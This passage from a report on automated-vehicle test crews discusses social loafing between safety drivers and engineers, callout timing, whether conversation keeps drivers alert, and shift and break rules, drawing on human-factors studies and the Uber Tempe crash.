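Two people in one vehicle can also miss the same event, because sun glare or a parked lorry can hide a pedestrian from both. If half of the events that a lone watcher misses were impossible for anyone in the vehicle to see, adding an equally careful colleague would raise the detection rate to about 89 percent, instead of the 96 percent expected if their misses were independent.

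Adding people to a crew can eventually make it less reliable. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) cites a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who assumed that each additional person makes everyone about 15 percent less reliable. In his calculation, crews of two or three still did better than one person, but larger crews did worse.

### Social loafing in shared monitoring

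Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin, tested whether a second watcher catches more failures in two laboratory experiments for *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants monitored an automated system and cross-checked its work while doing other tasks. Some monitored alone and others shared the monitoring with a partner. Among those with partners, one group believed only the team's performance would count, while the other expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards.

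People who shared the monitoring and expected no individual feedback made fewer cross-checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined the partners' results, these teams did no better than one person. People who shared the monitoring but expected individual feedback monitored about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person.

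The drop from 80 to 60 percent in the invented example is also a 25 percent fall, and there the pair still came out slightly ahead. An experiment can easily miss an advantage that small, so Cymek's result doesn't prove that the second person added nothing. It does show that loafing can cancel most of the benefit of adding a second person.

The 2016 experiment shows in more detail how this happens. Cymek and colleagues asked 36 people, nearly all of them students, to run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They calculated orders for chemicals, opened and closed valves to change a coolant, and monitored an automated process. They had 144 opportunities to check the automation's diagnosis, each of which required clicking on two sets of raw data.

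| Who was monitoring | Full cross-checks out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| One person who believed a partner was also checking | 85 | 59% |
| Two such partners, counting a check by either | 125 | 87% |

If two people each checked 59 percent of the time, independently of each other, together they would cover about 120 of the 144, close to the pairs' 125. The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, so the second person may have helped a little or not at all. The pairs' advantage was clearest in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked more often, while those with a partner checked slightly less. The automation never failed during the experiment, so these figures measure how often people checked, not how many failures they caught.

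*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), an earlier study that did include failures, found that people who believed they had a partner checked less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. Telling participants they would receive individual feedback reduced the problem.

The 2016 set-up encouraged loafing. The partners had identical monitoring duties, sat behind partitions and were not allowed to talk. The researchers had also faked the teamwork, since the two workstations were not connected. But *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?* (Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier, 2021) combined 622 comparisons of effort in teams and alone, and found no overall difference. People worked harder or less hard in a team depending on whether the team could do without their contribution, whether they could compare themselves with others, and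 whether anyone could evaluate their work.

Researchers disagree about whether laboratory studies overstate or understate loafing. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues, in *In field settings group members (often) show effort gains*, argue that psychologists' reliance on the laboratory has made loafing seem almost inevitable. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* reports the opposite concern from Cymek's research group, that loafing could be worse in an ordinary workplace with routine tasks and little feedback, because people in a laboratory know that someone is watching them. Either account could fit a test vehicle, depending on whether the engineer has a distinct job and whether anyone at the company checks how well the engineer does it.

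### Checking one after another

Two people find many more targets than one when each has time to make a full inspection. In Cymek (2024), *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, people searched simulated breast X-rays for a rare letter E. When neither inspector could see the other's marks, pairs found 71 percent of the targets, compared with 40 percent for people working alone. Two independent inspectors would have found about 65 percent, so the pairs showed no sign of loafing. They also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 in 320 images compared with 1.6 for one person.

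In a second version, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a colleague and were almost always right. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. But when the marks stopped appearing in the last quarter of the test, pairs still found 67 percent of the targets, while people working alone found 36 percent.

A crew on the road can't fully copy this arrangement, because the driver and engineer watch the scene during the same few seconds and nobody can inspect it again before the vehicle reaches it. The engineer also writes tags while watching the road, whereas Cymek's inspectors had only one task. In an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, second inspectors had other work to do at the same time, as the engineer does, and they cut their checking substantially. Cymek suggests that workload might explain the difference between the two experiments.

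People who check a reliable machine's work can also become less attentive without changing where they look. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), participants searched circuit boards for defects, and some believed that a robot had already inspected the boards. Those participants found an average of 3.3 of the five defects that the robot had supposedly missed, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups searched almost the entire surface of the boards. A safety driver also supervises a machine that is usually right, and could look at the road all day while taking in less of it.

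### Flight crews

In the Berlin experiments, both partners did the same monitoring. A flight crew is closer to a test crew because one person controls the vehicle while the other has separate work. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone on a simplified flight simulator. An automated aid signaled when to respond to gauges and points on a map, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

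In the pairs, the "pilot" steered and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped monitor the displays while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second crew member made no significant difference to either figure. The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), reports the same result.

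An engineer typing tags is in much the same position as a co-pilot doing multiplication. The co-pilot also had to tell the pilot about a problem before anyone could respond, so some warnings may have failed at that point. Students taught about people's tendency to over-rely on automation followed 2.6 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Just telling people to verify the instructions had no significant effect.

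Professional crews also miss a great deal. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, observed 60 airline flights and recorded 899 departures from procedure, many of them minor. The crews caught 18 percent of these, but only about 6 percent of the lapses in monitoring. The study had no solo pilots for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the second pilot helped.

Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9 percent of the first officer's deviations, but first officers caught only 12.1 percent of the captain's. The observers, seated behind the pilots, could not tell whether a pilot had missed a deviation or had noticed it and kept quiet. An engineer who is only allowed to recommend a takeover could similarly hesitate to speak up, especially beside an experienced driver.

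In an Apache helicopter, the person in front manages the sensors and weapons while the one behind flies, a division of work even closer to a test crew's. *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration* (Bakx, 2010) studied a European unit through interviews, observation and mission recordings. The unit's pilots backed each other up extensively, but Bakx warns against trusting this blindly, partly because a colleague who keeps correcting mistakes can hide them from everyone else. If an engineer regularly warns a driver in time, the log shows a run of safe takeovers but no sign that the driver's attention is slipping. The tag should therefore record who noticed the problem first.

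### What changes in a test vehicle

The driver and the engineer watch different things. The engineer will miss many road hazards while looking at the screen, but may see a bad plan before the vehicle starts to carry it out. This difference makes the engineer harder to replace, which should reduce loafing, but it also means the simple formula for two equal watchers doesn't apply.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 dangerous events are road hazards missing from the screen, and the other 40 are bad plans that the screen shows. Suppose also that the two people's misses are independent within each group. The rates below are invented.

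| Event | Driver alone catches | Engineer catches | Pair catches | Pair, if the driver drops to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road hazard missing from the screen | 80% | 20% | 84% | 76% |
| Bad plan shown on the screen | 80% | 70% | 94% | 91% |
| All events | 80% | 40% | 88% | 82% |

The engineer mostly helps catch the software's bad plans. If the driver relaxes because someone else is watching, the pair may still catch a larger share of all problems than a driver alone would, but fewer of the hazards that the software missed altogether. A company that counts only the total number of problems caught could overlook this decline.

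A driver and an engineer also know each other and can see what the other is doing, unlike the participants behind partitions in Berlin, so each can notice when the other stops paying attention. Each can also learn that the other is very reliable, which may tempt them to check less.

### How long a warning takes

To prevent a crash, the engineer has to notice the danger and speak, and then the driver has to look up and brake. The Uber car in Tempe was travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second. After it left the curve, the driver had about 52 metres, or 2.6 seconds, to start braking.

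The times below are assumptions for an alert engineer who is already watching the road and a driver who is looking down.

| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer notices the pedestrian and realises that the car is not reacting | 1.0 s | 20 m |
| Engineer says "brake" | 0.4 s | 8 m |
| Driver looks up and finds the pedestrian | 0.7 s | 14 m |
| Driver presses the brake | 0.4 s | 8 m |
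| Total before braking | 2.5 s | 50 m |

The car stops with 2 metres to spare. A driver who was already watching the road would skip the two middle steps and stop with 24 metres to spare. Relying on the engineer's warning therefore adds 22 metres to the stopping distance, even when the warning is prompt.

Even small delays reduce the remaining benefit of a warning. If the engineer needs another half second to look up from the laptop, the car hits the pedestrian at about 27 mph. If reading the screen or hesitating to speak delays the warning by a full second, the car hits at about 40 mph, barely slower than with no warning.

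A crew can save time by agreeing that the driver will brake at the word "brake" and look for the reason afterwards. On the same assumptions, the car would stop 16 metres short. But a mistaken warning could then cause a rear-end collision, so the engineer should say "brake" only for something visible on the road ahead and use ordinary callouts for everything else.

Warnings about the vehicle's planned path can come much earlier. If the screen shows that the path will enter a closed lane in five seconds, the vehicle still has 100 metres to go at this speed. The crew can complete the whole sequence in half that distance, and the driver may not need to brake hard.

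### Whether being watched changes behaviour

A colleague who notices a phone in the driver's hand has minutes to object. However, another person's presence alone may not keep the driver attentive. In the laboratory study *Facilitating Sustained Attention*, 132 people watched for rare signals for 24 minutes. They raised fewer false alarms when someone present was evaluating them, but the mere presence of another person did not significantly improve their performance.

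Claypoole and Szalma (2017), in *Examining Social Facilitation In Vigilance*, also found fewer false alarms and faster responses when a supervisor was present. Faster responses would help a safety driver more than fewer false alarms would, since an unnecessary takeover usually does little harm.

These experiments measured attention to a task, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a colleague deters phone use. Uber's 18 recorded violations don't settle that either. A colleague probably does deter it if the driver expects them to object or report it. But if two friends both checked their phones on a quiet stretch, each would encourage the other by making it seem normal.

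Telling people they are accountable may not make them feel accountable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to impose accountability had no significant effect. The pilots who felt accountable may already have been more careful. A notice in the cab reading "You are both responsible" is therefore unlikely to have much effect unless somebody follows up on it.

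### Checking that both people are watching

The cheapest remedy is to give the driver and the engineer separate duties. The driver should watch the road as though nobody else were watching it, and only the engineer should be responsible for reporting bad plans and faults on the screen. The driver would have no backup if the engineer never watched the road, so the engineer should still look up at set places. The company can check this more easily than it can check whether the engineer follows a general instruction to help watch the road.

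Each person also needs individual feedback and needs to know in advance that they will get it. The driver's feedback could cover how quickly they took over after the first visible sign of trouble. The engineer's could cover which bad plans appeared on the screen and how many led to a callout. Asking people how hard they are trying is a poor substitute, because Torka and colleagues found that people whose effort had fallen in a team did not report it.

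Reviewing cabin video can supply some of this feedback if the camera covers both seats and the reviewer picks moments at random. The driver in Tempe was looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, so a reviewer who checked ten random moments from that drive would have had about a 98 percent chance of catching her looking down at least once. A single glance is weak evidence of inattention, but three or four in ten would have justified watching the whole recording.

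Video shows where people look, but to measure what they notice, a company can inject faults on a closed track, as it might when training a new pair. Airport security similarly adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage, which also keeps screeners used to finding things. Besides faults on the engineer's screen, the test should include hazards that appear only on the road, such as a soft dummy standing in for a pedestrian. If each person has a silent button to press when they notice a fault, the company can tell whether someone who said nothing had missed it or had noticed it without speaking up.

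The faults should be rare and come after long uneventful stretches, because people who expect one every few minutes will watch more carefully than they do at work. This makes testing slow. To distinguish a pair that catches 96 percent of faults from a driver who catches 80 percent alone, a company would need about 60 faults with each arrangement. If loafing has reduced the pair's rate to 84 percent, it would need about 1,400 with each. (Both figures give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.) Few companies could run that many, but a test with 60 would at least show whether adding a second person comes close to the calculated gain.

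## Talking to the driver: alertness and distraction

Talking to a safety driver can make them more alert, but it can also slow their reaction to a hazard. Experiments have found both effects, though none of those below tested a safety driver with an onboard engineer. They used ordinary drivers, mostly in simulators, and many were steering the car themselves.

### Two minutes of conversation on a test track

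*Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a road test. Forty ordinary drivers rode around a closed track in Australia in a Renault Zoe adapted to drive itself. For the first half hour they watched videos and responded to three requests to take over. They then sat with nothing to do for seven identical laps of about three minutes each. A trained safety driver sat beside them, but the researchers told them not to talk to that person.

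On the sixth lap, a voice agent running on GPT-4 talked with 25 of the drivers for 120 seconds. It asked what they could see around them and whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15 drivers did the lap in silence. Everyone rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 before the drive, at the start of the fifth lap and at the start of the seventh.

In the group that talked, sleepiness rose during the monotonous laps and fell after the conversation. The silent group ended the drive significantly sleepier than it began. The two groups differed significantly only at the last rating. On video, the drivers who talked scanned their surroundings more and fidgeted less, although some still yawned and blinked slowly.

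The last rating came about a minute after the conversation ended, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts. It also compared conversation only with silence, so a different kind of interruption might have worked as well. The average rating across both groups stayed below the midpoint of the scale, so the drivers were not very sleepy. Most importantly for a test crew, Cockram and colleagues left the final takeover out of their analysis, so the results don't show whether the drivers who felt more awake also took control sooner.

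In interviews, nearly all the drivers said the agent was useful for staying awake, though one found it "alerting, but, yeah, really boring". Drivers who had not become sleepy were more likely to call it a distraction. One participant worried that a question about what was around the car might make people take their eyes off the road.

### Feeling awake and reacting faster

Simulator studies of automated driving also found that talk reduces sleepiness, but their results differ on whether it speeds up reactions. In *Exploring the effectiveness of a digital Voice Assistant to maintain driver alertness*, by Mahajan, Large and colleagues, 24 people took two drives, each with about 25 minutes of automation. On one drive, a voice assistant started a short exchange roughly every three minutes, often about traffic or the route. Six people nodded off without the assistant, and nobody did with it. People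 also looked more often at the road ahead, the mirror and traffic signals when they had the assistant.

When the car signalled them to take over, they put their hands on the wheel sooner but their feet on the pedals later, and were no faster overall. The people who talked most put their hands on the wheel 1.33 seconds sooner than those who talked least, but they may have been more attentive to begin with. How much someone talked made no significant difference to how sleepy they felt, so listening may be enough, and an engineer need not press a quiet driver to chat.

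A larger simulator experiment, *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023), gave 180 students a phone conversation, a trivia game or neither. Some drove manually and others had partial or full automation. In the last five minutes everyone drove manually, and a slow vehicle pulled out in front of them. Talking and trivia made the students feel less tired but did not affect how quickly they braked.

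The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which drivers who texted or talked during the automated part of the drive did not show the slower braking that automation otherwise caused. But Neubauer, Matthews and Saxby (2014), in *Fatigue In The Automated Vehicle*, found that games and conversation improved driving only while they lasted and did not speed up responses to later events. Talk seems to make people feel awake more reliably than it makes them react faster, so a company should be cautious when a driver says that chatting keeps them sharp.

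Researchers have studied human co-drivers less than voice agents. Cockram and colleagues describe a 2019 simulator experiment by Bier and others that compared driving alone with driving beside a co-driver or while playing a trivia game. The co-driver and the game both delayed fatigue, and the game was better at keeping people engaged over time.

### Timing the conversation

Conversation seems to help most when it comes late in a dull drive. Atchley and Chan (2011), in *Potential benefits and costs of concurrent task engagement to maintain vigilance*, had people drive manually in a simulator for about 25 minutes. A simple word task improved their driving when it came at the end of the drive, but not when it continued throughout. Chan and Atchley, in *Potential Benefits of a Concurrent Verbal Task When Feeling Fatigued*, then found a similar benefit on a longer drive.

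In the fullest version, *A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness* by Atchley, Chan and Gregersen, students drove a simulated motorway manually for 90 minutes. One group heard single words in about the last ten minutes and answered each with the first word that came to mind. A second group did this throughout the first ten minutes and for two minutes in each later stretch. A third listened to a radio show, and a fourth drove in silence. The table shows how much the car's lane position varied at the end; a smaller figure means steadier steering.

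| Group | Variation in lane position at the end |
|---|---|
| Word task only at the end | 0.38 m |
| Radio show | 0.46 m |
| Word task throughout | 0.49 m |
| Silence | 0.55 m |

The drivers who began the word task late also became more alert by a measure of brain activity. But the group that did the task throughout later recalled only 34 percent of the billboards they had passed, compared with 64 percent for the silent group. Billboards are not hazards, but the result matters because a safety driver has to notice things that nobody has told them to look for.

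Atchley and colleagues had to exclude 29 of 69 participants because of equipment failures and movement in the recordings, which left only ten people per group. Steadier steering is also doubtful evidence of attention. *Hierarchical control and driving* (2015) found that on a predictable road, people kept their lane better when a mental task took their attention away from driving. Practised drivers steer largely by habit, and thinking about steering can make them worse at it. The brain recordings partly address this objection, but the steering results may not apply to safety drivers, who don't steer while the car is driving itself.

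### Passengers and phone calls

Conversation impairs ordinary driving. *Does Talking on a Cell Phone, With a Passenger, or Dialing Affect Driving Performance?* (2018) combined 106 experiments with a total of 4,382 participants. People talking on a phone, hands-free or not, reacted more slowly, detected less and had more collisions than people who were only driving. Talking with a passenger had similar effects.

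A passenger can see the road and stop talking when it gets busy. Mahajan and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Drews and others for the view that talking about the traffic avoids distracting the driver. But in *Simulated Driving Performance is Worse with a Passenger*, Rivardo, Pacella and Klein (2008) found, contrary to their expectations, that people drove worst beside a passenger who could see the road. When the passenger could not see it, they drove no worse than with no passenger. The pairs were chatting about holidays, and the researchers suspected that this topic and the participants' casual attitude had affected the result. Seeing the road may help only if the passenger uses it to decide when to be quiet.

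Crash records conflict on whether drivers are safer with passengers. Lee and Abdel-Aty, in *Relationship between presence of passengers and freeway crash characteristics*, studied three years of crashes on 36 miles of motorway in Orlando, Florida. They concluded that drivers behave more safely with passengers and that the risk of crashing falls as the number of passengers rises. In Spanish collisions where only one driver had broken a traffic rule, drivers with passengers had about 31 percent lower odds of being the offender. In Australia, however, drivers with passengers were almost 60 percent more likely to have a crash that led to hospital treatment, and the risk more than doubled with two or more passengers.

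None of these figures isolates the effect of conversation. People drive with passengers on different trips, at different times and in different moods than when they drive alone, and a passenger may make a driver more careful without speaking. The crash records are therefore weak evidence about how an engineer should talk to a safety driver.

### From driving to supervising

The experiments on passengers and phones, the crash records and the word tasks all come from manual driving, where talking competes with driving for the person's attention. A safety driver on an empty road has attention to spare, so a short conversation could distract them less and help them more than it would a manual driver.

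However, the studies of automated driving probably underestimate how much conversation impairs a safety driver. In the test-track and voice-assistant studies, the car asked the driver to take over. A spoken message or a beep can get the attention of someone who is deep in conversation, but a safety driver often has to notice an error without any alert. Unannounced failures are hard to detect even in silence, and the experiments on manual driving found that conversation makes people worse at detecting things. A crew should assume that it also makes safety drivers worse at noticing errors until someone has tested this.

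### What distracts a driver in a test vehicle

Off-topic talk is the easiest distraction to recognise. A story about last weekend is unrelated to the road, so it gives neither person a reason to look up. If the engineer is also reading the laptop while talking, they can't see when the driver needs quiet.

Technical questions are harder to rule out because they are part of the job. "Why do you think it slowed there?" is better asked at the debrief than halfway through a merge, when the driver would have to recall one event while handling another. Atchley and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tracked moving objects more slowly while coming up with words that fit a rule than while having a conversation. They suggest that people can drop an ordinary conversation when they need to, but not a word game. A question from a colleague who is waiting to type the answer may be just as hard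 to drop.

A screen can distract the driver even when nobody speaks. In the 2018 review, dialling a phone made performance much worse on many measures. Dialling also occupies the hands, so it isn't exactly comparable to glancing at a laptop, but at 45 mph the vehicle travels 40 metres during a two-second glance. A screen protector like Kodiak's removes the temptation to look. It doesn't help if the engineer turns the laptop round and says "Look at this", so the engineer should describe the picture aloud and save it for the debrief.

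Pressure to let the system continue affects the driver's decision more than their attention. Electrek, citing Business Insider, reports that some drivers in Tesla's Project Rodeo test programme said Tesla trained them to wait as long as possible before taking over, because this produced more data. According to The Drive, this "critical intervention" team stepped in only to prevent a collision. None of the nine drivers interviewed had been in a crash involving the software, but nine is too few to show that the practice is safe. Their cars ran driver assistance rather than an automated driving system, but an engineer who hopes to record a failure has the same reason to want the driver to wait.

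The engineer can create this pressure with a remark as mild as "Let's see what it does". At the speed of the Tempe car, waiting half a second longer can turn a stop just short of a pedestrian into a collision. Resimulation can often estimate what the system would have done in that half second, so the extra data is seldom worth the risk. The crew should agree before the trip how close the vehicle may get to other road users, and the engineer should never ask the driver to let it get closer. After a takeover, the engineer should also avoid saying "It would have made it", because the driver may wait longer next time.

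### Rules on talk and devices

The US Federal Aviation Administration's "sterile cockpit" rule bars airline pilots from non-essential talk and activity during taxiing, take-off and landing, and in other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise, but allows them to chat higher up.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium instead restricts conversation by subject. Whenever the vehicle is moving, even on an empty road, crews should talk only about its safe operation. It makes sense to be stricter than aviation because airliners at cruising height are usually miles apart, while a car on a quiet road may be only seconds from a pedestrian. The Tempe crash happened late on a Sunday evening, not in heavy traffic.

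A rule about subjects also fails to stop an engineer from asking a relevant question at a bad moment. "Did you notice how late it braked?" concerns safe operation, so the rule would allow it even in the middle of a roundabout. A company needs the airlines' rule about timing as well as the consortium's rule about subjects.

The consortium's rule probably gives up little of the alerting benefit. The agent on the Australian track asked drivers to describe their surroundings, and much of what Mahajan's assistant said was about traffic and the route. A crew could have similar conversations without breaking the rule. The trivia game in Bier's experiment would break it, and so would a chat about football. No experiment described here compared talk about the road with more entertaining talk, which might keep drivers awake longer but would give them less reason to look outside.

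The larger danger is that crews read the rule as an instruction to keep quiet. Callouts are frequent in traffic, when the driver is already busy, and rare on an empty road. A crew that speaks only to make callouts will therefore be silent for long stretches when the driver most needs something to do.

The consortium's other limits on distraction are more specific:

- The safety driver may not use a personal device while the vehicle is moving. The engineer may not use one while the system is driving, but may operate the equipment needed to monitor it.
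- Nobody may eat, smoke or vape in a moving vehicle.
- A radio must not distract the crew or drown out the vehicle's alerts.
- Headphones and earbuds are forbidden. This would rule out the bone-conduction headphones through which the Australian drivers heard the agent, so a company that wanted to try one would need a loudspeaker.

The wording on personal devices would let an engineer check a phone as soon as the driver takes over. That is when the engineer should be recording what happened, so a company would do better to ban personal devices in both seats whenever the vehicle is moving.

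### A proposed speaking protocol

The protocol proposed below is based on this evidence, but nobody has tested it on a crew. Under it, what the engineer may say depends on how demanding the road is for the driver.

| Demand | Typical situations | What the engineer may say | Sample phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Something is in the vehicle's path and the vehicle is not reacting | One agreed word | "Brake" |
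| High | Junctions, merges, lane changes, roadworks, people near the road, and after a takeover until the driver says "stable" | Warnings and callouts, but no questions | "Cyclist right, planned path too close" |
| Moderate | Steady traffic with no manoeuvre planned | Facts the driver will soon need, then silence | "Merge in one mile. This version may hold its speed" |
| Low | A clear, empty road with no manoeuvre planned for the next two minutes | A short exchange about the road, lasting up to two minutes | "Free to talk?" "What could catch it out before the next exit?" |

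The driver decides which level applies, because the driver can see the road and knows how hard it is to watch. If the driver and engineer disagree, the stricter level applies. The driver can end any exchange by saying "quiet", without giving a reason, and the engineer should then stop talking, even mid-sentence. The engineer should also stop talking without being asked when brake lights appear ahead.

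On an empty road, the engineer can reasonably start by talking to the driver about every ten minutes. Mahajan's assistant spoke every three minutes, which annoyed some people, while drivers on the Australian track suggested check-ins every 10 or 20 minutes. The driver's preference should count too. A driver who is already alert may find the questions distracting, so the engineer can wait longer between them.

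The best questions are ones the driver can answer by watching the road ahead. "What do you think that lorry will do?" keeps the driver's eyes on the road, while "What can you see around us?" can lead the driver to look out of the side window. Questions about what the system might get wrong are especially useful because they remind the driver to expect a failure. The engineer should look up from the laptop while they talk, since talking may make the driver slower to notice a hazard.

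The answers can also show how tired the driver is. If the driver yawns, blinks slowly or takes a long time to answer, the engineer should say "You sound tired. Let's stop at the next safe place" instead of asking another question. Atchley and colleagues point out that a break or a nap is the best remedy for fatigue, and a lively conversation could hide the need for one.

A company could test the protocol on a closed track by injecting faults that give the driver no alert. Some faults should come during an exchange, some five minutes after one, and some after half an hour of silence. If drivers take over more slowly during an exchange than after the long silence, the company should shorten the exchanges or drop them. If drivers are faster during an exchange but no faster five minutes after it than after the long silence, the conversation helps only while it lasts.

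## Planning shifts of different lengths

People get worse at supervising an automated vehicle the longer they do it, and conversation helps only for a while. A company therefore has to decide how long a safety driver may stay in the seat, and whether the onboard engineer can take a turn. The evidence for this decline is good, but there is very little evidence about how long a test crew's shift should be.

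### Google's employee trials

In 2012 and 2013, Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, let employees who had not developed its system try it on motorways. The car stayed in its lane by itself but needed constant supervision. The employees had two hours of training, and they knew that the system was experimental and that Google was monitoring them. *Waymo’s Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, reports that some of them still used personal devices, took their hands off the wheel for long periods or slept while the car drove. By the end of the trials, every participant had clearly been inattentive at some point.

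Google found incautious behaviour in 66 percent of sessions longer than 30 minutes, compared with 11 percent of those shorter than 15 minutes. This difference appeared within two weeks of continued use.

Part of the difference is to be expected, because a longer session gives people more time to do something careless. Suppose the short sessions averaged 10 minutes and the long ones 45. If people were equally likely to lapse in every minute, a rate of 11 percent in the short sessions would imply about 41 percent in the long ones. The actual figure of 66 percent would then suggest that people also became more careless as the session went on. But these averages are assumed, and the 11 and 66 percent figures alone don't show how quickly attention fell.

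Test crews differ from these employees in ways that should help them stay attentive. Safety drivers train for weeks or months, supervision is their job, and they can lose that job for using a phone. Many also work on city streets, which are less monotonous than a motorway. But trained drivers can still become distracted. The driver in the Tempe crash watched her phone early in a shift, and investigators found no sign of fatigue.

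### How quickly attention falls

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) tested whether ordinary drivers become less vigilant over time when they watch for hazards in a simulated automated car. The drivers detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning and tended to react more slowly, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018). In a follow-up simulator study, people's ability to react to hazards that the car could not detect fell by as much as 21 percent after 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019). Greenlee said in Rice University's *Warning* (2019) that drivers were clearly not staying alert and that the problem grew with time.

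Attention also declines on real roads. The *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* summarises a study in which people drove a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac, with and without driver assistance. Their vigilance fell more with the assistance on, and the size of the fall varied from car to car, so a break schedule that works for one test vehicle may not work for another.

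Being responsible for watching the road may delay sleepiness. In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) recorded the brain activity of 23 people with no experience of automated cars. Each person took three 17-minute rides in a prototype on a German test track. On one ride they drove manually, and on another they had to supervise the car constantly and intervene if it failed. For the remaining ride, the researchers told them that the car would ask in advance if it needed help.

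People were sleepier when they could wait for the car to request a takeover than when they drove manually, by 0.8 points on a nine-point scale, and the brain recordings were consistent with this. Constant supervision did not differ significantly from manual driving. That is encouraging because constant supervision is closest to a safety driver's job, but the rides lasted only 17 minutes, and the experiment measured sleepiness and workload, not missed hazards. A safety driver whose car has needed no help for weeks may also start to behave as though it will request a takeover when it needs one.

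In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers noticed some pedestrians approaching from the left later at night than during the day. That delay leaves less time to spare for a lapse in attention, so a company has reason to use shorter turns on night shifts.

### What safety drivers say about their hours

Safety drivers report fewer problems than the experiments would suggest. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers in China for *Work with AI and Work for AI*. The drivers took regular breaks and typically drove for no more than an hour at a time, on busy city roads. Few said their attention fell during long periods of supervision, and some said it sharpened, but one described feeling very tired at the end of the day.

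Chu and colleagues suggest that the breaks and the unpredictable streets might explain these answers, but warn that drivers may not have wanted to admit to lapses. Drivers may also fail to notice lapses, because vigilance can fall well before a person feels sleepy, as Favaro and colleagues point out.

Some of the Chinese drivers worked alone and others with engineers. One driver said his engineer was too busy to handle everything and had taught him some code so he could help adjust the program. Work like this may make a long day more interesting, but the driver should do it only while parked.

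For *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024) interviewed six bus drivers who supervised an automated minibus in Oxfordshire. The drivers worked in pairs from 7 a.m. to 6:30 p.m., with two half-hour breaks, and took turns at the wheel. They began with two-hour turns, switched to one hour because the work was intense, and went back to two hours within four days. Most thought the turns could be longer, since they drove ordinary buses for four hours at a time. They also said they were less tired than after a normal shift.

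The bus drivers were busy, however. On the first route, some took over two to four times in each 12-minute circuit, not counting places where they always had to drive manually. With a departure every 15 minutes, that comes to 16 to 32 takeovers in two hours. A former Uber operator in Tempe said that an hour or two could pass without one. A company whose vehicle rarely needs help should not copy the bus drivers' two-hour turns just because they found them comfortable. Flower and colleagues also had no measurements of the drivers' reaction times.

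By the second route, most drivers felt confident enough to work without a colleague on board, but they still wanted frequent crew changes and rest periods. The bus company agreed to let them choose whether to work alone or in pairs. Working alone all day would be difficult, because nobody else could take the next turn at driving.

### Hours and break rules

| Organisation | Limit on hours | Breaks | Source |
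|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, before the crash | 10 hours of driving | 20 to 40 minutes after at most 4.5 hours; a further recommendation of 20 minutes every 2.5 hours | NTSB |
| Uber, from December 2018 | 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift | Compulsory after 2 hours | NTSB |
| Industry guidance, 2019 | Each company sets its own | 15 minutes every 2 hours, as a baseline | Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium |
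| Waymo's framework | No fixed number of hours | Extra breaks when someone reports or shows signs of fatigue | Favaro and colleagues |
| Companies in China, 2022 | Typically no more than an hour at a time | Regular | Chu and colleagues |
| Oxfordshire minibus, 2023 | An 11.5-hour shift shared by two drivers, with turns of one or two hours | Two half-hour breaks | Flower and colleagues |

Uber's new rules cut the longest that operators could be required to go without a break from 4.5 hours to 2, and the most they could drive in a shift from 10 hours to 4. According to the NTSB, Uber had no dedicated fatigue policy before the crash. Its only communication with operators on the subject was a memo reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home without being disciplined.

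The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium admits that there is no definitive research on shift limits for safety drivers. It advises companies to adapt federal limits from other kinds of transport: eight or nine hours of flying for airline pilots, ten hours for air traffic controllers, eleven hours of driving for lorry drivers, and twelve hours for railway crews. These are daily maximums and don't measure how long someone can watch an automated system without a break. A lorry driver is also steering for those eleven hours, while a safety driver may have nothing to do. Companies that test self-driving lorries must obey the legal limit, but they should not aim to schedule drivers right up to it.

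The consortium recommends adjusting breaks to the difficulty of the roads, the maturity of the system and the driver's rest since the last shift. A better system is harder to supervise, so drivers' turns should usually get shorter as the system matures. Favaro and colleagues make a similar point about industry guidance that allows less specialised training for drivers of late-stage prototypes. These drivers may know less about the technology, but they need at least as much protection against fatigue.

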